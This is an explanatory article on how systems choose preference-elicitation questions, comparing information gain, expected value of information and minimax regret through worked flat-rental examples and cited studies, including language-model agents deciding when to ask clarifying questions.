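# Choosing preference questions by regret and value of information instead of parameter uncertainty

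## How systems learn preferences by asking, and the case for ignoring near-ties

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking them. Shopping sites use it to recommend cameras, market researchers use it to test product designs, and engineers use it to train robots and chatbots on human judgements. People tire of questions, and experts charge for answering them, so a system can usually ask only a few, and much of the research is about how to choose them.

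A system can learn a person's preferences by asking the questions that would reveal most about their tastes, or by asking those that would most improve the choice it will eventually make or recommend. These approaches often pick similar questions, but they differ when a question is hard to answer. There is an appealing argument that the second approach can skip such questions.

### Options, weights and noisy answers

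Suppose a system is helping someone rent a flat. Each flat has features, and two will do for an example: closeness to work and size, each scored from 0 to 10. The person has a utility function, a rule that gives every flat a number for how good it is for them. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

utility = w × closeness + (1 − w) × size

The system can look up the features, but it does not know the weight w. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, describe two ways to represent this uncertainty. The system can keep a set of possible weights and eliminate those that conflict with the answers, or it can keep a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the weights, and update it by Bayes' rule. The set requires no initial probabilities, but one mistaken answer can eliminate the true weight. A belief is less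 sensitive to mistakes but requires more computation and a starting distribution.

A query asks the person a question, usually which of two options they prefer. For example, flat A scores 8 for closeness and 2 for size, while flat B scores 3 and 7. If closeness has weight w and size has weight 1 − w, their utilities are 2 + 6w and 7 − 4w. The gap, or true difference in utility, is 10w − 5 in A's favour. Anyone who truly prefers A must have a w of at least 0.5, so a reliable answer removes half of the possible weights. The system updates, asks another query, and eventually stops and recommends the flat that now looks best.

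The same loop runs at much larger scale. In *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023) describe each item, such as a film, by a learned list of numbers, keep a bell-curve belief about each user's weights on those numbers, and ask the user to pick a favourite from a short list. When language models are trained this way, the options are two replies to the same prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that the features come from inside the model itself (4,096 of them in one mid-sized model), and that engineers call the fitted utility function a reward model.

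People do not always pick the option that is better for them, so the system needs a response model: an assumed probability of each answer, given the person's true utilities. The most common one is the logistic response model, which language-model researchers know as Bradley-Terry. For a comparison of two options it gives

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(γ × gap))

where the gap counts as a positive number and γ (gamma) sets how reliable the person is. At a gap of zero the answer is a coin flip. Viappiani and Boutilier work out two other values: at a gap of 1/γ the person answers wrongly about 27% of the time, and at 5/γ under 1% of the time.

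A near-tie is a query whose gap is small compared with this noise, so whether a query is a near-tie depends on who is answering. A gap of 0.5 is easy to judge when γ = 10, but when γ = 1 the respondent chooses the wrong option 38% of the time.

### Asking to pin down the weights

Parameter-focused selection means choosing the query expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an answer that comes out one way with probability p, it is

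H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in bits. It equals 1 when p is one half and falls to 0 when the answer is certain. A similar formula covers a belief over weights. The information gain of a query is the entropy of that belief now, minus its expected entropy once the answer is in.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

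information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer given the weights

The first term measures how unsure the system is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the person's weights exactly and the only uncertainty left came from noise in the person's answers. This form is convenient because a comparison has two possible answers, while the weights may have thousands of dimensions.

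Market researchers have long chosen questions in a similar way. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) describes how adaptive product surveys moved from geometric rules of thumb to methods that reduce entropy directly. In AI safety, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses information gain to work out which goal an AI agent's designer intended. For language models and other systems that learn from human feedback, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that most existing work selects queries by some measure of uncertainty.

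There are decent reasons to choose questions that reduce uncertainty about the weights. Houlsby and colleagues point out that working out the value of a better decision can require a great deal of computation, and that the designer may not know which decisions the model will be used for. Learning the weights well guards against both problems.

A system learns nothing from an answer it can already predict, so a parameter-focused rule favors questions whose answers it cannot predict. But nobody can predict a person's answer when the options are nearly tied for them. A rule that selects questions with 50–50 predictions could easily fill the questionnaire with pairs on which the person is close to guessing.

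*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot learning how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. The robot starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the right one. It uses volume removal, a popular rule that picks the query expected to rule out the most candidate weights. The rule cuts the range in half, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. This question is optimal according to the rule, but nobody could answer it in practice.

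They also prove that a query offering the same option twice gets the highest possible score under volume removal. They argue that the rule works in practice only because the optimisation tends to get stuck before it finds this useless query.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, deliberately seek out near-ties, reasoning that pairs with small differences in reward are the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative to ask about. Near-ties matter to them because they want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, so a mistake over a tiny gap counts as much as a mistake over a huge one. They reject scoring a model only by the quality of its top choice, since a model can pick the best of three replies and still rank the other two in the wrong order.

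### Unpredictable answers and nearly equal options

The worry conflates queries whose answers the system cannot predict with queries whose options are nearly equal for the person.

In the earlier example of flats A and B, with γ = 1, suppose the system has established that this person cares only about closeness or only about size, and gives each a probability of 50%. Then w is 1 or 0, and the gap is +5 or −5. The system cannot predict which flat the person will pick, but the person finds the question easy and errs less than 1% of the time. If they pick A, the system's confidence that they care about closeness rises from 50% to over 99%. The answer carries about 0.94 bits, close to the one-bit maximum for a two-way answer.

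Now take two flats, one of which scores 0.01 higher on both features. The gap is 0.01 whatever the weights w are. Again the system cannot predict the answer, but this time the person can hardly tell the flats apart. The answer carries no information about w, because it is equally likely under every possible w.

The table works through these two cases and three others, all with γ = 1.

| What the system believes about the gap | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Average entropy given the weights (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
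|---|---|---|---|
| +5 or −5, equally likely | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| +0.01 or −0.01, equally likely | 1 | just under 1 | 0.00002 |
| exactly 0.01 | just under 1 | just under 1 | 0 |
| exactly 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Plain uncertainty sampling uses only the first column of numbers. It picks the query whose answer is hardest to predict, so it can barely separate the top four rows. The method is still in use. *CoAct* (2026), a paper on training language models from preferences, includes as a baseline a rule that picks the pairs whose order the model is least certain of. Information gain subtracts the second column, which brings the scores of the near-ties down to almost zero. The robot's question about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second belongs in the third row, because the system can determine that the difference is tiny without determining which speed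 is better.

Houlsby and colleagues note that, without the second term, a system can keep choosing cases near the decision boundary or where the answers are noisiest. Mindermann and colleagues say that the first term alone selects for noise in the user's answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) warns that asking questions only because the robot is unsure of the answer leads to confusing queries that teach the robot little.

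In a study with real users, Bıyık and colleagues gave each participant 30 queries in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain. Fifteen people judged simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, and twelve judged a physical robot arm. They rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three settings. Volume removal produced several pairs that people said they could not tell apart. The study was small and compared two parameter-focused rules, but it shows that such a rule can avoid questions that are too hard to answer.

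So the general criticism of parameter-focused selection is too strong, because information gain already gives less weight to the near-ties that the system recognises. However, two things limit this effect.

The first is the response model. Information gain can avoid hard questions only if this model makes errors more likely on them. Pallone and colleagues assume that the chance of a slip does not depend on the gap between the options. If people slip 10% of the time on every query, one that splits the belief evenly is worth about 0.53 bits, whether the options are very different or nearly identical. The robot's question about speeds would again get the maximum score.

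The second limit appears late in the process. Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much a further comparison contributes once the system roughly knows the weights. The contribution grows with the difference in features between the options, and the formula includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the answers. With γ = 1, that factor is 0.25 at a gap of zero, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and below 0.01 at a gap of 5. Among pairs that differ equally in their features, near-ties therefore contribute the most. If the system has narrowed w to between 0.49 and 0.51, the gap between flats A and B is at most 0.1, and the person is close to guessing. Yet those two flats may still be the best pair to ask about if the goal is a more precise w, because the system can already predict the answers to easier questions.

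One way to avoid near-ties is to pick pairs of replies with a large predicted difference in quality. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) did this in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, and their method matched or beat earlier ways of building training data with as little as a sixth of the annotations. They chose such pairs for their value as training data, and a language model did the annotating, so the result provides little evidence about human error.

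### The argument for ignoring near-ties

Another option is to stop seeking a more precise w. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) object that many different weights lead to the same best behaviour. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting routes clustered around a few values, because whole regions of weights produced much the same route. The same applies to the flats. If A and B are the only two on the market, a w of 0.6 and a w of 0.9 both mean renting A, so a query that tells those weights apart is wasted.

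In decision-focused selection, the system chooses the query expected to improve the final decision most. The two main ways to score a query are by expected value of information (EVOI) and by regret. EVOI is the expected utility of the best decision after the answer, minus that of the best decision now. Regret is the utility lost by taking an option instead of the best available one, and regret-based scoring favors queries that reduce the largest regret still possible.

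Wilde and colleagues use a version of regret, and they claim a side benefit for it. Two routes with high regret differ a lot in what they cost the user, so the user should find them easy to tell apart. No separate rule for asking easy questions would be needed. Spelled out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. People err mostly on near-ties.
2. An error on a near-tie costs little. Someone who picks the wrong one of two flats whose utilities differ by 0.01 loses 0.01.
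3. Decision-focused selection favours questions where an error would cost much.
4. So decision-focused selection avoids the questions people answer worst, or at least is not hurt by them.

The conclusion contains two claims of different strength. The first is that the system avoids asking the person about near-ties. The second is that such questions don't make its final decision worse, which could hold even for a system that asked them constantly.

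## Scoring a question by the expected value of its answer

EVOI measures the value of a question in the same units as the value of the options. If a question has an EVOI of 1.5, the person can expect to end up with an option 1.5 units better than if the system stopped asking now. The argument for ignoring near-ties depends on this measure.

### The calculation

A new market has three flats, again scored from 0 to 10 for closeness to work and for size. Flat A scores 10 and 0, flat B scores 0 and 10, and flat C scores 6 and 6. With a weight of w on closeness and 1 − w on size, A is worth 10w, B is worth 10(1 − w), and C is worth 6 whatever w is. The system has no information about w, so it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. We assume for now that the person never makes a mistake.

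The system scores the question "A or B?" in four steps.

1. Find the best expected utility now. The average w is 0.5, so A and B are worth 5 each on average and C is worth 6. The system would recommend C and expect 6.
2. Find the probability of each answer. The person prefers A if w is above 0.5 and B if it is below, so each answer has a probability of 50%.
3. Find the best expected utility after each answer. If the person picks A, then w lies between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75. A is now worth 7.5 on average, which beats C. If the person picks B, the same sum gives 7.5 for B.
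4. Average the results of step 3, weighted by the probabilities from step 2, and subtract the result of step 1. This gives 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 7.5 − 6 = 1.5.

As a formula, with the sum running over the possible answers:

EVOI = Σ P(answer) × (best expected utility after that answer) − best expected utility now

If the question is "A or C?", the person picks A when w is above 0.6, which has a probability of 40%, and A is then worth 8 on average. Otherwise the person picks C, and w lies between 0 and 0.6, with an average of 0.3. The best flat in that case is still B, which is worth 7 on average. The expected value after the answer is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.4, so the EVOI is 1.4.

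A system that knew w exactly would recommend B when w is below 0.4, C when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and A when it is above 0.6, and the person would get 7.6 on average. Perfect knowledge of w is therefore worth 1.6, which is the most that any number of questions can achieve. The single question "A or B?" is worth 1.5.

EVOI is also never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer and make the recommendation it would have made without asking. A question's EVOI is zero when the system would make the same recommendation whatever the person replied.

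### Answers that change nothing

Suppose the person has picked A over B, so w lies between 0.5 and 1. For its second question, the system could invent two flats, one scoring 1 for closeness and 0 for size, and the other scoring 0 for closeness and 3 for size. Their utilities are w and 3(1 − w), which are equal at w = 0.75, so the answer splits the remaining range in half. Because the person makes no mistakes, the information gain equals the entropy of the answer, which is one bit, the maximum.

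But the answer doesn't help choose a flat, because the system recommends A either way. If w is above 0.75, A is worth 8.75 on average. If w is between 0.5 and 0.75, A is worth 6.25 on average, which still beats C.

At the same stage, the system could instead ask "A or C?". There is an 80% chance that w is above 0.6 and the person says A, which is then worth 8 on average. There is a 20% chance that they say C, and the system switches to C, which is worth 6. The expected value is 7.6 with the question and 7.5 without it.

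| Stage | Question | Information gain (bits) | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, w between 0 and 1 | A or B? | 1 | 1.5 |
| Start, w between 0 and 1 | A or C? | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| After "A over B" | Invented pair, splitting at w = 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| After "A over B" | A or C? | 0.72 | 0.1 |

The two criteria rank the questions in the same order at the start, but they disagree after one answer. Once the person has also picked A over C, the expected value of any further question is zero, although w could still be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. A parameter-focused system could keep asking questions to halve that range for as long as the person kept answering.

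*Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2012) compared choosing questions by expected value of information (EVOI) with choosing them by entropy, using real ratings of 1,003 films by 5,831 users. The system chose one more film for each test user to rate, then recommended another. The loss was the user's rating of the best film the system could have recommended, minus their rating of the film it did recommend. Choosing the extra film by EVOI reduced this loss significantly more than choosing at random, especially when the system had few ratings. Choosing by entropy did about as well as choosing at random.

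This comparison is a bit unfair to parameter-focused selection because the entropy rule is closer to plain uncertainty sampling than to information gain. It picked the films whose ratings varied most across the whole population, without any measure of whether a film would reveal anything about the particular user.

### From business statistics to prenatal tests

The idea is older than recommender systems. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer showed how to calculate what a sample of data would be worth to a business before collecting it. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) explicitly contrasted this approach with entropy, which depends only on probabilities and so cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker, because it leaves out the consequences.

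In both cases the uncertainty was about a fact in the world, such as demand for a product. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) applied the same calculation to the decision maker's own utilities. They treated a new patient's utility function as a random draw from a population of similar patients, so a question about her preferences has a value of information, like any other test.

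Their example was prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can choose one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, each with some risk of miscarriage, or refuse both. Clinics had often applied one utility function to everybody and so recommended testing to all women over 35. The alternative was a long interview covering dozens of possible outcomes. The questions were "standard gambles", in which the patient says whether she would prefer some outcome for certain or a lottery with probability s of the best outcome and 1 − s of the worst. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so her answer shows whether her utility for that outcome is above or below s.

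Chajewska and colleagues proved that only a few of the infinitely many possible values of s need to be considered. When the utilities are independent of one another, the most valuable s is always a point where two competing strategies are equally good. In the flats example, the best first split of w is at 0.5, where A and B tie. After the person picks A over B, the best split is at 0.6, where A and C tie, and any split above 0.7 is worth nothing. Splitting away from the tie is less valuable because it leaves some people with a recommendation that suits the others in their group better than it suits them.

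A woman whose utility is almost exactly s will find the question hard to answer, but given the system's estimates of her other utilities, the two strategies are almost equally good for her.

One test of the method used utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. Four-fifths of them were used to fit the population distribution, and the rest were used to simulate interviews. The system stopped asking questions once the expected loss from its current recommendation fell below a threshold. With a loose threshold, it asked between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04. A tighter threshold raised the average to between 5.9 and 9.0 questions and cut the average loss to 0.015 or less. The model had 108 outcomes, so most of the utility function was still unknown when the system made its recommendation.

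### Looking only one question ahead

All of these scores value the next question as if it were the last, an approach researchers call "myopic" EVOI. This can badly undervalue questions that are useful only as part of a series. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example in which no single question has any value but a short series does.

There are six risky outcomes, arranged in a ring, and one safe outcome. The person loves two neighbouring outcomes on the ring, with a utility of about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, with a utility of about 0.05 each. The system does not know which pair they love, and the six pairs are equally likely. It can choose the safe outcome, with a utility of about 0.75, or one of six gambles, each a 50–50 chance between two neighbouring outcomes.

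Without any questions, each gamble is worth about 0.35, so the system should choose the safe option, which is worth 0.75. Suppose it asks about one outcome on the ring and learns that the person loves it. Two pairs remain possible. The best gamble is worth 0.95 if the system guesses the right pair and 0.5 if it guesses the wrong one, for an average of 0.725. That is still below 0.75, so the system keeps the safe option. A second question would identify the pair and raise the person's utility to 0.95, but a myopic system asks nothing because the first question scores zero.

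Boutilier's solution was to plan the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting in steps without seeing the true state. The hidden state is the person's utility function. At each step the system can ask a question, which costs something and changes only its belief, or make a final recommendation, which ends the process. The value of a question then includes the value of the best follow-up to every possible answer:

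value of asking = −cost + γ′ × Σ P(answer) × (value of the best next step after that answer)

Here γ′ is a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later gains count for less. The best next step may be another question, so the formula refers to itself. The system therefore has to solve it for every belief it might reach.

Even a small problem, with four outcomes and six possible decisions, took Boutilier's program more than three hours of computation in advance. The resulting strategies generally needed few questions, but they often got stuck in loops or produced nonsensical questions because the approximations were loose. Computers have improved greatly since, but the number of possible conversations still grows exponentially with their length. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) instead uses myopic EVOI as the simpler and more common choice,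 and Viappiani and Boutilier call the full sequential model impractical for anything but trivial problems.

The flats give a milder example of what the shortcut misses. Suppose each question reduces the value the person gets by 0.05. Myopic EVOI starts with "A or B?" and then always needs a second question comparing the winner with C, so the person ends up with 7.6 − 0.10 = 7.50. If the system starts with "A or C?" instead, the person says A 40% of the time and the system can stop. Otherwise it asks "B or C?". This takes 1.6 questions on average, so the person ends up with 7.6 − 0.08 = 7.52. The question with the lower EVOI is therefore the better one to start with, though only by 0.02.

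Boutilier's ring also shows a problem with using EVOI to decide when to stop. Biyik and colleagues suggest stopping once EVOI falls below a tolerance or below the cost of a question. That works for the flats, but on the ring the system would stop without asking anything. The expected loss that Chajewska and colleagues used would at least show that something was wrong, since the safe outcome falls about 0.2 short of what the person could have had. It would not help the system choose a question, because every question would still have an EVOI of zero.

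### The best question is also the best shortlist

Even myopic EVOI takes a lot of computation when there are many options, because for every possible pair and each possible answer, the system has to update its belief and search through all the options again. Viappiani and Boutilier first published a shortcut in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010), which also gives some insight into what makes a good question.

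A system can use a pair of flats as a shortlist, from which the person takes the flat they prefer, or as a question, where the person says which flat they prefer and the system can then recommend any flat on the market. The theorem is that, if people answer without mistakes, the best shortlist of a given size is also a question of that size with the highest EVOI. The system therefore doesn't need to replace flats the person will probably like with unusual ones chosen to reveal more about their tastes.

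The proof replaces any given question with a new shortlist, made up of what the system would recommend after each possible answer. Someone choosing from this shortlist can pick the recommendation they would have received by answering the original question, or any other they like better, so they get something at least as good. The new shortlist is therefore worth at least as much as the original question.

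The substitution turns any question into a shortlist worth at least as much as the question, so no question is worth more than the best shortlist. The best shortlist can also be used as a question, and it is then worth at least its value as a shortlist, because the system can always recommend whatever the person picks. This makes it at least as valuable as any other question.

The flats bear this out:

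| Pair | Expected utility as a shortlist | Expected utility after asking it as a question |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A and C | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| B and C | 6.8 | 7.4 |

The pair A and B ranks first in both columns, with the same value in each. C is the best single recommendation at the start, but it is not in the best pair.

The substitution also works on "A or C?". The system recommends A if the person says A and B if they say C, so the new shortlist is A and B. It is worth 7.5, compared with 7.4 for the original question. The extra 0.1 comes from people whose w is between 0.5 and 0.6. They truthfully say they prefer C to A, so the system recommends B, but they would choose A if they saw A and B side by side.

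The system therefore never needs to invent options to ask the myopically best question. It can always build one from serious candidates for the final choice, where each option is what the system would recommend if the person picked it. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that this matters in practice, because behavioural scientists often criticise surveys that ask about hypothetical products. A system that chooses questions only to locate w has no such guarantee, so it could ask about flats scoring (1, 0) and (0, 3).

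At least one of the best questions is guaranteed to have this form, but other questions may tie with it. For example, an invented pair scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) also splits w at 0.5 and has the same EVOI of 1.5. Serious candidates can still be hard to tell apart. For a person with a w of 0.61, A and C differ by only 0.1.

Searching for a shortlist instead of a question saves a lot of computation. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011), searching directly for the best question among 506 options took two weeks, while searching for the best shortlist took two days. Building the shortlist greedily, one option at a time, took 0.93 seconds, and for pairs this method always achieves at least 75% of the best possible value. Repeating the substitution until the shortlist stopped changing took only 0.05 seconds, but this method has no such guarantee unless it starts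 from a good shortlist. If it starts with the single best option listed twice, the shortlist never changes and the resulting question has no value.

### When people make mistakes

The substitution argument relies on people picking their favourite from the shortlist. If they sometimes slip, the result depends on how they slip.

The theorem still holds with one change when noise is constant, meaning that the chance of a slip is the same for every pair. The best shortlist may now be shorter than the maximum length, because each additional option is another chance to pick the wrong thing. If the person in the example slips 10% of the time, the pair A and B is worth 7.0 both as a shortlist and as a question. The EVOI of "A or B?" drops from 1.5 to 1.0, which is still higher than the 0.92 for "A or C?".

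With logistic noise, where mistakes are more common when the gap in utility between options is small, the best shortlist and the best question can differ. Viappiani and Boutilier show this in an example with five options, each with two features, and utilities between 0 and 1. When γ is 10, so the person is fairly reliable, the same pair is both the best shortlist and the best question. When γ is 1, the best shortlist consists of the two options with the highest expected utility, (0.35, 0.68) and (0.9, 0.2), while the best question compares two extremes, (0, 0.75) and (1, 0). An extreme pair usually has a larger gap, so the answers are more reliable. With a shortlist, the person receives the option they pick, so it is safer to offer two decent options.

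The difference in value here is small. The best question leads to an expected utility of 0.570, while the best shortlist is worth 0.555, and in general the shortfall cannot exceed a limit that depends on γ and the length of the list. Noise reduces value much more, lowering the highest available EVOI from 0.124 without mistakes to 0.112 when γ is 10 and 0.020 when γ is 1. When γ is 1, half of the possible pairs have no value.

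Logistic noise also weakens the case against invented options. Suppose the person is asked to compare a flat scoring 100 for closeness and 0 for size with one scoring 0 for closeness and 100 for size. This question splits w at 0.5, as "A or B?" does, but the gap in value between the options is ten times as large, so the model predicts far fewer mistakes. Under the model, it is a better question than any real pair. A real person probably could not answer it that reliably, because nobody has experience with such flats, and the logistic model does not account for that.

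### Language models that decide when to ask

Some agents built on language models now use the same calculation to decide whether to ask the user a question before acting. A user who asks for a flight to London, for example, may have said nothing about price or layovers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use EVOI to make this decision, and the language model supplies every probability in the formula.

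At each turn, the method goes through the following steps:

1. The model writes a few candidate questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
2. It states how likely it considers each possibility, for example each disease that a patient might have.
3. For each question, it predicts the answer under each possibility. This gives the probability of each answer.
4. It imagines receiving each answer and restates its probabilities.
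5. The program computes the EVOI of each question and subtracts a fixed cost.
6. If the best question still has a positive score, the agent asks it. Otherwise the agent acts.

The tests used two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks. In the first, the agent guesses which of 100 animals the other player has in mind. In the second, it diagnoses one of 15 diseases, using material from real doctor-patient conversations. In the third, it predicts which of three flights a user would prefer, after seeing five of the user's earlier choices. In the fourth, it shops online for a user whose request has had details deleted. The rival methods were to ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide, or keep asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold.

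The EVOI agent matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, counting a few narrow losses as matches. The researchers had tuned the rivals' settings for each condition, while the EVOI agent had none to tune. In one of the narrow losses, with GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the EVOI agent scored 14.14 on the combined animal and disease tasks, and a rival with a fixed limit of 20 questions scored 14.40.

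Two dialogues compare an agent that uses EVOI with one that asks questions until it is 90% confident. A correct animal earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question deducted 0.05. In the animal game, the EVOI agent stopped after about eight questions with the right answer, at 55% confidence, while the threshold agent continued to the seventeenth. In the medical case, the threshold agent stopped at the ninth question with the wrong diagnosis, while the EVOI agent continued to the thirteenth and got it right. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that EVOI accounts for how many points a mistake would lose, which a confidence threshold ignores.

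The EVOI agent's two clear defeats came when the penalty per question was highest. On the combined tasks with Gemini, it won by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question but lost by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty, so on average it should do at least as well as an agent that asked nothing. The model most likely overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that both models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

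The researchers also chose the stakes themselves instead of calculating them. They decided that a diagnosis was worth ten times as much as an animal, and that every question burdened the user equally. Chajewska and colleagues had noted in 2000 that a system could easily assign a greater burden to questions that are harder to answer, and Boutilier's model gives each question its own burden. If the agent treats all questions as equally burdensome, it has no reason to prefer an easy question to a hard one of equal value.

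The predicted answers matter even more for near-ties. In the medical task, the model had to predict a plain yes or no for each disease, based on how the disease typically presents. A patient who is unsure whether the pain is on the lower left side fits neither answer. Unless the model predicts this uncertainty, the agent will value the question as though the answer were reliable.

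## Choosing questions to reduce worst-case regret

EVOI depends on how likely each possible weight is. The flats example assumed that every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A system with no basis for such probabilities can instead keep a set of possible weights and choose its recommendation and questions by how much the person could lose in the worst case.

### Recommending against an adversary

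Without knowing the person's utility function, the system can calculate how large their regret might be, but not its actual size. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, make this calculation in three steps.

1. Pairwise maximum regret is the most the person could lose by getting option x instead of option y, across every utility function u that the system still considers possible:

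   pairwise maximum regret of x against y = max over u of [u(y) − u(x)]

2. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise maximum regret against any available option.
3. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any option achieves. The system recommends the option that achieves it.

The calculation resembles a game between the system and an imaginary adversary. The system recommends a flat. The adversary then picks a utility function that fits the person's answers so far and names the flat the person should have had, choosing both to make the recommendation look as bad as possible. The named flat is always the best one under the chosen utility function, because any other would make the loss smaller.

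Flat A is worth 10w, flat B is worth 10(1 − w), and flat C is worth 6. Before any questions, w can be anything from 0 to 1, and the possible losses are as follows.

| Recommended flat | Most the person could lose against A | Against B | Against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the system recommends A, the adversary sets w to 0, which makes A worth 0 and B worth 10. If the system recommends C, the adversary can set w to 1 and compare C with A, or set w to 0 and compare C with B. Either way, the person loses only 4. Minimax regret is therefore 4, and the system recommends C.

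### What the guarantee costs

Boutilier and colleagues give practical reasons for working this way. Realistic probabilities for the utility functions of a wide range of users are hard to find and hard to compute with, while upper and lower bounds are much easier to get. Maximum regret also limits the loss whatever the true probabilities are. If all weights are equally likely, for example, a person who gets C loses 1.6 on average, well under the limit of 4. Some companies that bought goods through automated systems wanted this kind of guarantee and objected to "leaving money on the table", even when the odds of doing so were low.

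The drawback is that the system ignores probabilities even when it has good ones. Suppose that 99 in 100 renters have a w above 0.9. A is worth at least 9 to each of them and C only 6, but the minimax rule recommends C as long as w could be 0.

The rule can also change its choice between two options because of a third that it doesn't recommend. Suppose the market has only flat C and a new flat, D, which scores 9 for closeness and 4 for size. The maximum regret is 2 for D and 3 for C, so the system recommends D. If flat B then comes onto the market, the maximum regret rises to 6 for D and 4 for C. The system switches to C, although neither flat has changed.

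Boutilier and colleagues defend minimax regret against the long-standing criticism that it is too cautious. They argue that a few well-chosen questions can bring it close to zero, at which point the cautious choice is nearly as good as the best one. This defence depends on a good way to choose the questions.

Maximin, a more familiar cautious rule, recommends the option with the highest utility in the worst case, but it is a poor guide to choosing questions. C guarantees the person a utility of 6, and no question about w is certain to improve on that, because the true w might be 0.5, where no flat has a utility above 6. Maximin therefore gives every question a value of zero. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that this happens often. Regret avoids the problem here because it compares C with the best flat the person could have had under the same utility function.

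### Three ways to pick a question

The simplest strategy is called "halve the largest gap", where "gap" means the distance between the upper and lower bounds on one parameter of the utility function, not the difference in utility between two options. The system finds the parameter with the largest gap and asks whether its true value is above or below the midpoint. Either answer halves the gap.

This strategy is parameter-focused, but it comes with a guarantee about regret. Minimax regret can never exceed a ceiling m, which Boutilier and colleagues calculate by taking the widest range in each part of the utility function and adding these up. With n parameters, n questions are enough to halve the ceiling, so the number of questions needed to bring regret down to a target ε is at most about

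n × log₂(m / ε)

With 10 parameters and a ceiling of 64, for example, 60 questions reduce regret to 1 or less. The strategy's weakness is that it doesn't account for which parameters matter. Information gain has the same weakness, as the EVOI example with two invented flats showed.

In the "current solution" strategy, the system asks the person to compare the option it would recommend now with the one the adversary would name. If the person prefers the recommended option, the answer rules out the utility function that the adversary picked. If they prefer the other option, the system learns that its recommendation was not the best. When the questions are about single parameters, the system asks about the parameter with the widest range among those that affect either option. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) explains that the strategy considers only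 the parameters that define the current minimax regret.

The third strategy scores each question directly by the regret that could remain afterwards:

worst-case regret after a question = the largest minimax regret that any possible answer would leave

The system asks the question with the lowest score. This is the worst-case counterpart of EVOI and uses the least helpful answer instead of the average over answers.

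The table applies these scores to the flats. The invented pair comes from the EVOI example, where the flats score (1, 0) and (0, 3).

| Possible values of w | Question | Regret left if they pick the first | Regret left if they pick the second | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (regret now 4) | A or B? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 (regret now 4) | C or A? | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 1 (regret now 1) | A or C? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
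| 0.5 to 1 (regret now 1) | Invented pair, splitting at w = 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, the current-solution strategy compares C with one of the adversary's two equally good choices, say A. If the person picks A, w is at least 0.6 and A is certainly the best flat. If they pick C, w could be anything from 0 to 0.6. The system's safest recommendation is then B, which could fall short of the best flat by 2 if w is 0.6. "A or B?" is a better question because it leaves a worst-case regret of 1 whatever the answer.

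Once the person has picked A over B, the current-solution strategy asks "A or C?", and the answer to that one question identifies the best flat. Halving the range of w takes more questions. If the person's w is 0.55, for example, C is the best flat, but a system that keeps halving the range has to split it at 0.75, 0.625 and then 0.5625 before it can be certain of C.

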